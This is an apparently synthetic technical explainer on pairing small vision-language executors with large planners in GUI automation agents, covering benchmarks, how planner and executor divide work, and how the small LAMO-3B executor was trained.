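# Small vision-language models as executors for large planners in GUI automation

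## What are the planner and the executor in a GUI agent?

A GUI agent is a system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), such as its windows, buttons and text fields. Many applications have no programming interface, so the screen is often the only way for an agent to use them. A user gives the agent a goal in ordinary language, and the agent reads the screen and issues clicks, taps, swipes and keystrokes to achieve it. It usually reads the screen with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and produces text. Some GUI agents use one model for everything, while others use a large model, the planner, to decide the next step and a small model, the executor, to turn that step into an action at a specific location on the screen.

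Suppose a user asks a phone agent to set an alarm for six on Saturday mornings. The agent takes a screenshot of the home screen and passes it to the model with the request. The model outputs the action "open the Clock app". The code around the model, known as the harness, carries out the action, waits for the screen to change and takes a new screenshot. This one shows the list of alarms, so the model's next action is to tap the plus button. It then chooses actions to set the hour, set the day and tap Save, with a new screenshot before each one. When the new alarm appears in the list, the model outputs a signal that the task is complete, and the loop ends.

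Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write one turn of this loop as

aₜ ~ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

where g is the goal, oₜ the observation at step t (here the screenshot), mₜ whatever the agent has kept from earlier steps, and aₜ the next action. The symbol π stands for the policy, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions; the agent draws one of them.

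The formula doesn't specify what is inside π. In the alarm example, every tap involves two different problems. The first is deciding what to do next, such as adding a new alarm rather than editing an old one. This requires an understanding of the goal, a record of what has already happened and some knowledge of how clock apps work. The second, called grounding, is finding the screen position that a description refers to. For the plus button, that position might be 540 pixels across and 2,100 down.

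A split agent gives these problems to different models. The planner reads the goal, the history and the screen and writes in words what to do next. Its message may be a step instruction, which covers a single action ("tap the plus button"), or a subtask, which takes the executor several actions ("set the time to 6:00"). The executor turns the message into a concrete action on the current screen. Some executors, called grounders, return only coordinates and leave the type of action to the planner. Names vary between papers. *MAGNET* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a phone agent with a memory of past tasks, calls the two roles planner and actor. Some of its experiments used the same model for both roles, so a split agent does not always have two different models.

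An end-to-end agent, also commonly called "monolithic" or "native", plans, grounds and acts with a single policy. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025) formally distinguishes this kind of agent from a pipeline, in which the action is a = f(π), where f is a handwritten workflow wrapped around the model's policy π. A "model-native" agent has no f, so the model's policy is the agent's policy. The paper's examples are UI-TARS, GUI-Owl and OpenCUA. The distinction is less sharp in practice, since even an end-to-end agent needs a harness to take the screenshots and carry out the actions.

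Model size usually means the number of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Small here means roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Large means a frontier model, one of the most capable general models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell over the internet, generally without publishing a parameter count. *ScienceBoard* (2025), a benchmark of scientific software, ran a 7-billion-parameter grounder on one data-centre graphics processor. A model's size doesn't determine its role, though. *ScienceBoard* also tested UI-TARS-72B, an end-to-end agent about ten times as large as that grounder, while *ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a phone agent in which one 2-billion-parameter model handles both planning and execution.

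### Where the split came from

The division between planner and executor goes back to a finding about GPT-4V, the OpenAI model that could read images as well as text at the end of 2023. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a web agent called SeeAct. GPT-4V looked at a screenshot and described the next action in words, then a second stage matched the description to an element of the page. To find out which stage was failing, the researchers also tested a version in which a human annotator did the matching. This version completed 51.1% of 90 tasks on live websites, compared with 37.8% for the best automatic matching.

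That automatic method relied heavily on the page's HTML. A small ranking model selected 50 candidate elements, and GPT-4V picked one by multiple choice. A more visual method drew labelled boxes on the screenshot and asked GPT-4V for the label of the right one. On recorded pages, it got 14% to 24% of steps right, compared with 33% to 42% for multiple choice and 62% to 65% when a person did the matching. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V described the right action but picked the wrong box. In 54 of them it made up a label for an element that had none, and in the other 46 it failed to connect the right box with its label. GPT-4V could often describe the correct step without being able to identify its target. Planning was also far from solved, since almost half of the live tasks failed even when a person identified the targets.

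Later that year an overlapping team replaced the multiple-choice stage with a model trained only to locate targets on the screen. In *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) called the model UGround and the whole agent SeeAct-V. A general planner such as GPT-4o writes a description of the target, and UGround uses that description and the screenshot to predict the target's pixel coordinates. The agent no longer needs the HTML. The first UGround had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 10 million interface elements with descriptions, mostly from web pages. On ScreenSpot, a test of 1,272 single-step instructions, it located 73.3% of the targets, compared with 18.3% for GPT-4o alone.

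The gain on whole tasks was smaller at first. On AndroidWorld, a set of live phone tasks, GPT-4 with UGround completed 31.0% of tasks, barely more than the 30.6% completed by an earlier GPT-4 agent that chose its targets from a text list of on-screen elements. UGround had the advantage of needing only the screenshot. With GPT-4o as planner, the completion rate was 32.8%, and it rose to 44.0% when the team rebuilt UGround on a newer 7-billion-parameter base model.

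Gou and colleagues also made a general argument for the split. There are over a billion websites, many with their own icons, jargon and layouts, and they doubted that one model of any size would master them all. A separate grounder can learn a new domain without the planner being retrained, and a developer can attach it to whichever planner is best at the time. Others object that pipelines are brittle. Sang and colleagues hold that a pre-scripted workflow adapts badly to circumstances its designers did not foresee. Tang and colleagues observe that the earliest pipelines, which chained ready-made perception tools to a planner, accumulated errors and could not be trained as a whole. Both sides have a point, but neither argument settles how a trained grounder compares with a trained end-to-end model. The measurements from 2024 explain why people began to build agents in two parts, but they do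 not settle the comparison either, because GPT-4V and GPT-4o are now old models.

### The benchmarks

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests grounding alone. Each task consists of a full screenshot of a program such as AutoCAD or Photoshop and a short instruction that refers to one element on it. The model answers correctly if it returns a point inside the box that an annotator drew around that element. The benchmark has 1,581 tasks from 23 applications and three operating systems, collected with the help of people who had used the software for at least five years. The targets cover only 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in the older ScreenSpot. On a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, an average target would fill a square about 76 pixels wide.

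**AndroidControl** tests single steps on a phone. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, recorded 15,283 demonstrations by people using 833 Android apps. Before each action, the annotator typed a short note on what they were about to do, such as "set the hours to 6". Each test item is one step of a demonstration, and the model must predict the next action from the screen and the actions so far. In the High setting, the only instruction it receives is the overall goal, while the Low setting adds the annotator's note for that step. The score is step accuracy, the share of steps where the model gets both the type of action and its details (the target, the text to type) right.

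The Low setting is relevant to executors because the model receives an instruction for each step, as it would from a planner, except that a human wrote it. In the High setting, one model must both plan and execute. In the original experiments, the best fine-tuned model scored 71.5% on High and 86.6% on Low, so the step instructions raised its score by about 15 points.

In the other benchmarks, the agent acts in live software, and a program checks the result at the end. The main score is the success rate, the share of tasks whose final state passes the check. **MiniWoB++**, the oldest and simplest of these benchmarks, consists of about a hundred small artificial web pages with randomly varied details. *Android in the Wild* (2023) gives a typical MiniWoB++ command: "find and click on the center of the circle, then press submit". Code in the page checks whether the agent has done it.

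**AndroidWorld** (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) has 116 tasks across 20 real apps on an emulated phone, such as sending a text message, creating a calendar event and saving a drawing under a given name. The names, dates and messages change randomly between runs. The checker inspects the state of the device, for instance whether the right message is in the phone's message database, so any route to the goal counts. People complete 80.0% of the tasks.

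**OSWorld** does the same for desktop computers, mostly running Ubuntu, with 369 tasks in nine applications. Each task consists of a written instruction, a saved virtual machine that always opens in the same state, and a script that inspects the machine afterwards (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). **OSWorld-Verified** corrects errors in the tasks and checkers but keeps the same kind of task and score. Most recent desktop results use it, and according to *cua-speedrun* (2026), reported scores for several frontier models are now above the human level.

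The median OSWorld task behind those scores takes a person only about two minutes. The XLANG Lab and its collaborators therefore built a harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim, which involves extracting the amount from messy receipts, tracing the order through email and a bank site, and reacting to a new message that arrives halfway through. The main score counts only fully completed tasks, while a partial score gives credit for checkpoints, which average 27 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, with a partial score of 54.8%.

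### Screenshot accuracy and live success

ScreenSpot-Pro and AndroidControl use fixed screenshots, and a good result on them does not translate directly into completed tasks, partly because errors compound across steps. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Li and colleagues, who created AndroidControl, use this formula to show that finishing a five-step task 95% of the time takes 99% accuracy per step. By the same formula, an agent with their best Low score of 86.6% would finish such a task about 49% of the time, and one with their best High score of 71.5% would finish it about 19% of the time.

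The formula underestimates how well agents do because it assumes that they never recover from a mistake. Tests on fixed screenshots also underestimate them, because the screenshots record one route through a task and many tasks have several. Zheng and colleagues found that SeeAct with automatic matching completed 3.3% of its tasks when every step had to match the recording, but 37.8% on live websites, where a person judged the outcome.

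Two models can rank differently on recorded and live pages. FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model fine-tuned on web tasks, beat the text-only GPT-4 on recorded pages but lost to it on live ones, where it completed 8.9% of tasks and GPT-4 completed 13.3%. With 90 tasks, that is a difference of four tasks, so the reversal is suggestive at best. It does fit the general pattern, since a model trained to imitate recordings has an advantage when its actions are scored against a recording.

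Tests on fixed screenshots also leave out what happens after an action. In a live run, a tap that misses by a few pixels may open the wrong menu, and the next screenshot shows a state that no demonstrator reached. The agent has to notice this and recover. Over a longer task, it must also keep track of what it has already changed. For this reason, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* against treating progress in grounding as progress in professional work. The labels can hide the difference. Sun and colleagues, for example, use "SR" (success rate) for both the share of correct steps on recorded data and the share of completed tasks on AndroidWorld.

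In a split agent, the grounder can be scored alone on ScreenSpot-Pro but not on live tasks, because it only returns coordinates and needs a planner. The live success rate therefore measures the planner, the grounder and the harness together. Comparing two executors on live tasks is informative only if the planner and the harness stay the same.

Live benchmarks come closer to measuring what a user cares about, but they have faults too. Dong and colleagues re-examined 57 runs that OSWorld-Verified had marked as failures and found 10 verdicts wrong. In eight cases the agent had solved the task in a way that the checker did not accept, and in two the task was broken; one was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. They re-examined only failures, so the number of runs wrongly marked as passes is unknown.

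In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues recorded a frontier model's successful runs on OSWorld, then replayed the same clicks and keystrokes with a small script that took no input from the screen. The script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. Every OSWorld task starts from an identical state, so replaying memorised actions can look like skill. On DigiWorld, their own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. AndroidWorld, which uses random names and dates, falls between the two benchmarks. D'Oro and colleagues credit it with partial variation and OSWorld with none.

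Small score differences on fixed screenshots need similar caution. Tang and colleagues report that prompt wording, image resolution and coordinate format can each move a score by several points, and that papers often omit these choices. A two-point lead on ScreenSpot-Pro may come from a better model or just from higher image resolution.

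## What does each model do, and what passes between them?

An action on a screen has up to three parts: its kind (tap, swipe, type and so on), any text it enters, and its position. Split agents differ in how much of this the planner leaves to the executor, and in whether the planner sends one action at a time or several.

For example, a user might ask a phone agent to create a note called "Groceries" that says "milk, eggs". This takes six actions: open the notes app, tap the plus button, type the title, tap the space below it, type the text, and tap the tick to save the note.

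### The executor returns only a position

The narrowest job for an executor is grounding. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-EPG*, express this arrangement as two functions, one for each model:

pₜ, typeₜ, valueₜ = π(g, oₜ, hₜ)

coorₜ = φ(oₜ, pₜ)

Here π denotes only the planner, not the whole agent. The planner takes the goal g, the current observation oₜ and the history hₜ (a list of the actions so far). It returns a short description pₜ of what to do, the type of action, and a value such as the text to type. The grounder φ takes the screenshot and the description and returns the coordinates coorₜ. The harness combines the type, value and coordinates into one action. Because the grounder never receives the goal or the history, it can locate the button the planner describes but cannot check whether it is the right one.

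Some actions, such as opening an app or typing into an active field, need no coordinates, so the harness can skip the grounder. Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* when they recorded demonstrations for training other agents. GPT-4o was the planner, a 7-billion-parameter grounder located the targets of its clicks, and the harness carried out everything else directly. They also had GPT-4o compare the screens before and after each action and describe what the action had done, and they gave the planner that description at the next step. This helps the planner notice a missed tap, but it adds a second large-model call for every action.

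### The executor returns a whole action

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lightweight GUI Agents via Multi-role Orchestration*, leave the whole action to the executor. Their executor, LAMO-3B, has 3 billion parameters, and the planner is Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. The two functions become

cₜ = Planner(I_plan, g, oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

aₜ = Executor(I_exec, oₜ, cₜ)

I_plan and I_exec are fixed prompts that describe the planner's and executor's roles, and cₜ is the step instruction. The prompts give the planner the current screenshot, the last ten actions and any notes it has made, whereas the published equation gives it the earlier screens. The planner replies with its reasoning, an optional note and one action described in words. Only the action goes to LAMO-3B, whose prompt lists the available tools. LAMO-3B's reply contains a tool call, such as a click with coordinates or text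 to write.

For a tap, the executor does little more than grounding, since "tap the plus button" already specifies the action type. For a swipe or drag, it has to choose where the movement starts and ends, which can be too difficult for a small model. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2026) describes an iPhone agent built at Apple in which a 3-billion-parameter model turns each step instruction into an action type and coordinates. This model can swipe only in a general direction, so the harness sends all swipe instructions to Gemini 3.5 Flash instead. Duan and colleagues call the small model a grounding model, although it also selects the action type.

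The executor receives only the instruction and a screenshot, and it cannot request clarification from the planner, so the instruction has to be complete. Wang and colleagues' prompts therefore require the planner to put one action in each message, describe the target in enough detail to single it out, and mention the surroundings if several elements have the same label. They also require it to describe an OK button as the centre of the text "ok".

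The table follows the note task through both arrangements. The coordinates are invented.

| Planner's output with a grounder | Grounder returns | Planner's output with a step executor | Executor returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| open app: Notes | no call | "Open the Notes app" | open_app("Notes") |
| tap: round plus button, bottom right | (972, 2190) | "Tap the round plus button at the bottom right" | click(972, 2190) |
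| type: "Groceries" | no call | "Type 'Groceries'" | write("Groceries") |
| tap: empty space below the title | (540, 620) | "Tap the empty space below the title" | click(540, 620) |
| type: "milk, eggs" | no call | "Type 'milk, eggs'" | write("milk, eggs") |
| tap: tick at the top right | (1010, 150) | "Tap the tick at the top right" | click(1010, 150) |
| finish | no call | finish | no call |

Both versions make seven planner calls, one for each action and one to confirm from the last screenshot that the note exists. The grounder runs three times and the step executor runs six times.

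### The executor carries out a subtask

With a subtask, the executor runs its own loop. *GUITester*, an agent that looks for faults in software, uses existing GUI models such as UI-TARS in this role. *GUITester* (2026) gives the executor's function as

aₜ = Executor(sᵢ, oₜ, actions so far in subtask i)

where sᵢ is the subtask. The new input is the history. A step executor can start afresh at every call, but a subtask executor needs a record of what it has already done, or it may type the title twice. It also needs some way to stop.

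Zhang (2026), in *ScopeAct*, gives a detailed account of such an agent on phones. The planner is GPT-6.1 Sol and the executor is GPT-6 Luna, a faster and cheaper model. At the start, the planner divides the task into as few subtasks as it can. Each one comes with a stop condition that is visible on the screen and with the exact text to type, because the executor does not compose any text of its own. For the note task, one subtask is enough:

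- **Subtask:** open the Notes app, create a note and save it; stop when "Groceries" appears in the list of notes.
- **Text to type:** title, "Groceries"; body, "milk, eggs".

The executor then chooses the six actions one call at a time, with a new screenshot before each. On a seventh call, it finds the note in the list and returns DONE. The planner receives the final screen, checks it against the user's request and ends the task. The task takes two planner calls and seven executor calls in total.

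If something unexpected happens, the executor can return BREAK instead. Suppose a dialog offers a choice between storing the note on the phone and storing it in an online account. The planner receives the screenshot and the reason for the interruption, and writes the new subtask "choose 'On this phone', then save the note". This requires one more planner call. The dialog would also add one call in the other two arrangements, because they call the planner for every action and the dialog adds one action.

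In Zhang's system, the harness builds a list of possible actions from the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen's elements that Android provides, and the executor picks one. If the tree has no entry for a target, such as a point on a map, the planner supplies the coordinates. The executor's job is therefore easier than most, because it does not have to locate targets in the image (grounding), as an executor working from screenshots alone would.

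The harness adds its own checks to the executor's signals. Zhang's program rejects DONE if the required text is not in its field, and it takes control away from the executor after 12 actions, or sooner if screens repeat or nothing changes. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), which describes a desktop agent with several executors working in parallel, sets the limit at 25 steps per subtask and 200 for the whole task. Its planner receives different failure signals when an executor runs out of steps and when it gives up. A low limit interrupts executors that were nearly finished, while a high one lets a lost executor keep making changes that the planner may have to undo.

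In other designs, the executor also sends a written report. The executor in *AgBench* (2026) runs commands and edits files on a local machine, then sends the cloud planner a brief summary and one of three statuses: completed, blocked or needs_decision. The needs_decision status distinguishes a question of preference from a technical failure, and the planner can answer the question without changing the plan. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) relies less on the report and does not accept a statement that the subtask is complete as proof that it is. The *AgBench* planner keeps using the same executor, which retains its earlier context, while *LongHorizon-Harness* starts a new executor for each subtask and gives it only selected information.

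*GUITester* removes the judgement from the executor altogether. After every action, a separate monitor compares the old and new screens and returns DONE, FAIL or CONTINUE. This is done for a reason specific to software testing: an executor that works around a fault hides it from the tester. The same arrangement could support a weak executor in ordinary use, but it requires an extra model call after each action, so it would save little if the monitor were as large as the planner.

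### What each model sees

Nearly every design gives both models the current screenshot. The designs differ more in how the planner tracks what has already happened and in whether the executor receives the user's goal.

Screenshots are a poor record of a task's progress. In *Training High-Level Schedulers with Execution-Feedback Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon GUI Automation*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2025) showed three GUI agents pairs of screenshots from the same task and asked which came first. The agents did well on adjacent steps, but their accuracy dropped sharply as the steps got further apart. One reason is that the same screen can recur during a task. A phone's home screen, for example, looks the same before the first app is opened and after the third is closed. A list of past clicks doesn't help much either, since an entry like "click (540, 620)" doesn't record what was clicked.

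Deng and colleagues add a third model, the state tracker, which keeps a written summary of progress. After each action, it rewrites the summary using the goal, the previous summary and the executor's output. The planner reads this summary instead of the raw history. The tracker is a language model that does not see the screen, so if a tap misses, the summary may record a step that never happened. The planner then has to notice from the next screenshot that the summary is wrong.

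In Duan and colleagues' system, the planner itself carries information from one step to the next. At each step, it writes the next instruction and a remaining plan, which lists the high-level goals still to achieve. At the next step, it receives both as input, along with its earlier instructions and the reasoning behind them. In the note task, the remaining plan after the title might be "enter the text, save the note". The executor receives only the instruction.

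Most designs keep the goal from the executor in this way, and Deng and colleagues see an advantage in the executor not needing to understand what the user ultimately wants. *K^2-Agent* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) instead gives its 7-billion-parameter executor the overall goal along with each single-step instruction from a 72-billion-parameter planner. The goal can clarify an ambiguous instruction. If the planner writes "tap the file" and the screen shows two files, an executor that knows which one the user named can pick it. But the small model then has a second text to interpret, and it may act on the goal when it should follow the instruction.

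| Agent | Planner receives | Executor receives | Executor returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | goal, screen, past actions | screenshot, description of the step | coordinates |
| Wang and colleagues | goal, screenshot, last ten actions, own notes | screenshot, step instruction | whole action |
| Duan and colleagues | goal, screenshot, past instructions, remaining plan | screenshot, step instruction | action type and coordinates |
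| Deng and colleagues | goal, screenshot, summary of progress | screenshot, step instruction | whole action |
| Wu and colleagues | goal, screenshot, checklist for the task | screenshot, goal, step instruction | whole action |
| Zhang | goal, screenshot and its text, past actions, own notes, remaining subtasks | screenshot, accessibility tree, subtask, text to type, actions within the subtask | one listed action, DONE or BREAK |

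### Fewer calls or an easier job

A step instruction makes the small model's work much easier. On AndroidControl, LAMO-3B got 92.1% of steps right when it received a written instruction for each one and 65.5% when it received only the goal. This gap of almost 27 points is wider than the 15 points Li and colleagues found in 2024 with their best fine-tuned model. People wrote these instructions, so the higher figure shows what the executor can do with good ones, and if a planner describes the wrong button, the executor will press it.

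The drawback is that the planner must be called for every action. Zhang measured this on AndroidWorld by running several agents with GPT-6.1 Sol in all the large-model roles. An agent that paired it with a 7-billion-parameter grounder made 18.7 large-model calls per task, almost exactly one per action. SeeAct-V, with UGround as its grounder, made 30.3 calls per task, or about two per action. Zhang's own agent, which hands over subtasks, made 5.3 calls per task.

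That is still more than the two calls in the note example. Over 348 runs, the planner made one call per task to write the plan, about 1.2 to deal with interruptions and about three to review finished plans. The reviews are frequent because the planner also uses them to read the screen. The executor cannot read out a value, compare two entries or remember anything, so when a task depends on information from the screen, the plan stops there and the planner takes over. Copying expenses from one app to another will therefore need more planner calls than changing a setting, even if both take the same number of taps.

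Subtask size can also vary within a task. Zhang prompts the planner to make each subtask as long as possible, except on keypads, where every digit becomes a separate subtask because the executor tends to lose its place in a run of similar keys. These subtasks amount to step instructions, but one plan can contain them all, so the agent doesn't need a planner call for each.

Subtasks save calls only if the executor can judge its own progress, and small models struggle to do this. Zhang replaced GPT-6 Luna with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters and no extra training for the job. With a limit of 100 actions, success fell only from 96.3% to 89.9%. Under AndroidWorld's usual limits, which allow a median of 12 actions, it fell from 81.0% to 57.8%. Qwen returned BREAK 0.02 times per task, compared with 0.85 for Luna. On tasks both solved, Qwen took 18.6 actions to Luna's 12.7. It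 apparently carried on where Luna would have handed back control.

The planner's later interventions matter as much as the plan. Success dropped from 96.3% to 60.3% when Zhang ended every run at the first interruption, and to 74.4% when nothing checked the result after the last subtask. Another variant, in which GPT-6.1 Sol chose every action instead of giving subtasks, scored 79.9%. That variant also lacked the plan, the interventions and the final check, so we can't infer much from its score about whether the planner should give subtasks or single actions.

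An agent can also have subtasks and still call a large model at every step. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent in which a planner divides the task into subgoals, a second model decides on each action, and a third turns the decisions into tool calls. The second model does most of the reasoning. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in that role and cheaper models elsewhere, the agent completed 79.4% of 90 AndroidWorld tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter model in that role, it completed 10.0%. Zhang's 9-billion-parameter executor did far better at what looks like the same job, but it is a newer model, had a ready-made list of actions, and had a frontier model to plan for it and help when it got stuck. Favreau and colleagues' cheapest version had no frontier model.

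### One small model in four roles

LAMO-3B can also work without a large planner. For each action, Wang and colleagues run the same model with four different prompts, one after another. The **observer** receives the screenshot and describes it in detail. The **planner** receives the goal and the screen, and writes a paragraph-long plan with some tips, such as waiting for a page to load. The **allocator** receives the screenshot, the past actions, the description, the plan and the tips, then chooses one action and states it in words. The **executor** receives the screenshot and that action, and produces the tool call.

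The last role is the same as in the pairing with GPT-5. The allocator does what the large planner did there, except that the screen and the goal have already been analyzed. Its prompt does not include the user's goal, which reaches it only through the plan. If the planner leaves out the word "eggs", the allocator cannot detect the omission.

On 92 MiniWoB++ tasks, LAMO-3B completed 50.0% as an end-to-end agent and 60.9% when it played four separate roles, a difference of ten tasks. Wang and colleagues give two explanations. First, when one call analyses the goal, reads the screen and chooses a tool, the action sometimes doesn't match the reasoning. Second, a small model loses track of the history as it grows and repeats itself, whereas separate roles keep each input short. Both are plausible, but the four-role version also makes four calls for every action, so some of the gain may come from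 the extra computation. Counting the turn that ends the task, the note task would take 28 calls with four roles and seven with the end-to-end agent.

A better planner helped more than dividing the work into roles. The same executor completed 77.2% of the tasks when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the observer, planner and allocator. Wang and colleagues trained LAMO-3B for all four roles but still recommend a large planner for tasks longer than about ten steps.

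## How is a small model trained to be a reliable executor?

An executor has to hit small targets on crowded screens and follow instructions in whatever words the planner uses. Wang and colleagues built LAMO-3B from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model that found only 23.9% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. They trained it first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs, and then with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and a program scores them.

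### Five kinds of training data

LAMO-3B's training data came from about 300,000 recorded steps, 160,000 from phones and 140,000 from desktops and the web. The phone recordings contained screenshots and actions but lacked most of the text that LAMO-3B needed for its different roles, so two larger teacher models wrote it.

| Kind of data | LAMO-3B receives | LAMO-3B learns to produce | Teacher | Items |
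|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action alignment | screenshot, step instruction | tool call | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60,000 |
| Reasoning | goal, screenshot, past actions | reasoning and next action | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40,000 |
| Screen understanding | screenshot | detailed description | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20,000 |
| Goal planning | goal, screenshot | plan and tips | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18,000 |
| Grounding | screenshot, short description | coordinates and a fuller description | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30,000 |

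Action alignment teaches LAMO-3B the executor's job of turning an instruction into an action. To make the training data, the teacher receives a screenshot and a recorded action, such as a click at (268, 439), and writes the matching instruction, in this case to click the magnifying-glass icon at the top right. The teacher is prompted to leave out coordinates and include details such as colour and neighbouring elements, so its instructions resemble the ones that Wang and colleagues later request from GPT-5 and Gemini.

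The reasoning data is also written in hindsight. Gemini is given the correct next action and writes a first-person argument for it, with instructions never to mention that it had the answer. LAMO-3B therefore learns from arguments that always end in the recorded action, whether or not the reasoning would lead to that action on its own.

Some of the phone recordings used to train LAMO-3B come from AndroidControl, so its 92.1% on that benchmark's Low setting measures performance on data similar to its training data.

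Wang and colleagues made another 20,000 grounding items without a teacher. A program takes one screenshot as a background, pastes several others over it at random sizes, and calculates the target's new position. For example, if a plus button is at (972, 2190) on a phone screenshot, and the program shrinks that screenshot to 30% and places its top-left corner at (1500, 400), the button moves to about (1792, 1057). The instruction stays the same, but the target is much smaller and surrounded by many distractions. The published algorithm doesn't check whether another screenshot also has a plus button, so some items may have two right answers.

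### The perplexity-weighted loss

A model writes its output in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits. Ordinary SFT minimises the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the output. Wang and colleagues found that this taught the model to write good text but left its coordinates slightly off. They also noticed that coordinate digits tended to have high perplexity, meaning that the model was unsure of them. They therefore added a second term that gives uncertain tokens more weight:

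Eᵢ = −Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)

PPLᵢ = min(exp(√Eᵢ), β)

wᵢ = (1 + α · PPLᵢ / mean PPL) / (1 + α)

L = mean(CEᵢ) + λ · mean(wᵢ · CEᵢ)

Here pᵢ(v) is the probability the model gives token v at position i, Eᵢ is the entropy of those probabilities, and CEᵢ is the cross-entropy. Dividing by 1 + α makes the weights average 1. The settings were α = 0.5, β = 1.5 and λ = 0.09.

This example uses invented entropies for three tokens from the output "click(972, 2190)". The model gives "click" a probability of 100%, the digit 9 nearly 100%, and the digit 7 about 93%. Their perplexities (PPL) are 1.00, 1.22 and 1.50, so the mean PPL is (1.00 + 1.22 + 1.50) / 3 = 1.24.

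| Token | Entropy | PPL | Weight w | Share in the full loss, 1 + 0.09w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click | 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.084 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.99 | 1.090 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 1.65, capped at 1.50 | 1.07 | 1.096 |

The uncertain digit counts only about 1.1% more than the certain word. With these settings, the difference in weight between two tokens in the same output cannot exceed about 1.4%, because the cap keeps PPL between 1 and 1.5 and λ shrinks the whole second term. The cap also means that a digit for which the model splits its probability about evenly between two values gets the same PPL as a digit it predicts with 93% probability.

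The weighted loss had only a small effect, as expected from so slight a change. After SFT, the model scored 27.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro with the weighted loss and 26.1% with the ordinary one, a difference of about 17 targets out of 1,581. Without repeated training runs, we can't tell whether this difference is more than chance.

### A reward for each task

For the second stage, Wang and colleagues used GRPO, an RL method that compares a model's attempts with one another. The model makes eight attempts at the same item and a program gives each a reward. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The reward depends on the kind of data:

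- **Grounding:** the reward depends on how close the predicted point is to the target.
- **Step instructions and next actions:** the model gets one point for the right tool and one for the right value, such as the text to type. For clicks and swipes, the grounding reward replaces the second point.
- **Screen descriptions and plans:** the reward, from 0 to 1, measures word overlap with the teacher's text, with rarer words counting more.

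Every reward also includes a small penalty for length. Suppose the instruction is to type "milk, eggs" and the model makes eight attempts. In five it types exactly that and gets 2 points each, in two it types "milk and eggs" and gets 1 each, and in one it clicks somewhere and gets 0. The average is 1.5, so training reinforces the first five attempts and discourages the other three, most strongly the click. If all eight had scored 2, none would have differed from the average and the model would have learned nothing from the item.

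The action rewards measure something a user would care about. The word-overlap reward is cruder because it gives a low score to a sound plan worded differently from Gemini's.

### Where LAMO-3B's gains came from

Wang and colleagues tested the model after each training stage and with some components removed. The MiniWoB++ column shows results for the model working end to end, without a separate planner.

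| Version | ScreenSpot-Pro | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B before training | 23.9% | 34.6% |
| After SFT with the ordinary loss | 26.1% | 39.4% |
| After SFT with the weighted loss | 27.2% | 40.8% |
| After RL without the cluttered screenshots | 26.8% | 48.7% |
| After RL with them (LAMO-3B) | 36.1% | 50.0% |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests small targets, SFT added about three points and RL about nine. RL added nothing there without the 20,000 cluttered screenshots, which a simple program had pasted together. Wang and colleagues used these images only in the RL stage, so we can't tell whether SFT on the same images would have worked as well. On MiniWoB++, whose pages are small and simple, most of the RL gain came from the other RL data.

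The SFT gain on ScreenSpot-Pro is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere reports a score of 25.9% for the untrained model, which would cut the gain to 1.3 points. More seriously, none of these tests ran the model with a planner, so they show what improved its grounding and solo performance but not what made it good at following step instructions.

### Flawed instructions and varied wording

LAMO-3B's teachers rewrote instructions because the ones in public datasets are often poor. In *UI-Ins*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) inspected 1,909 items from three popular grounding datasets and found that 23.3% had flawed instructions, such as ones that matched several elements on the screen or none. The same model performed better when they trained it on a cleaned version of the data than on the original, even though the cleaned version was smaller (180,000 items versus 210,000).

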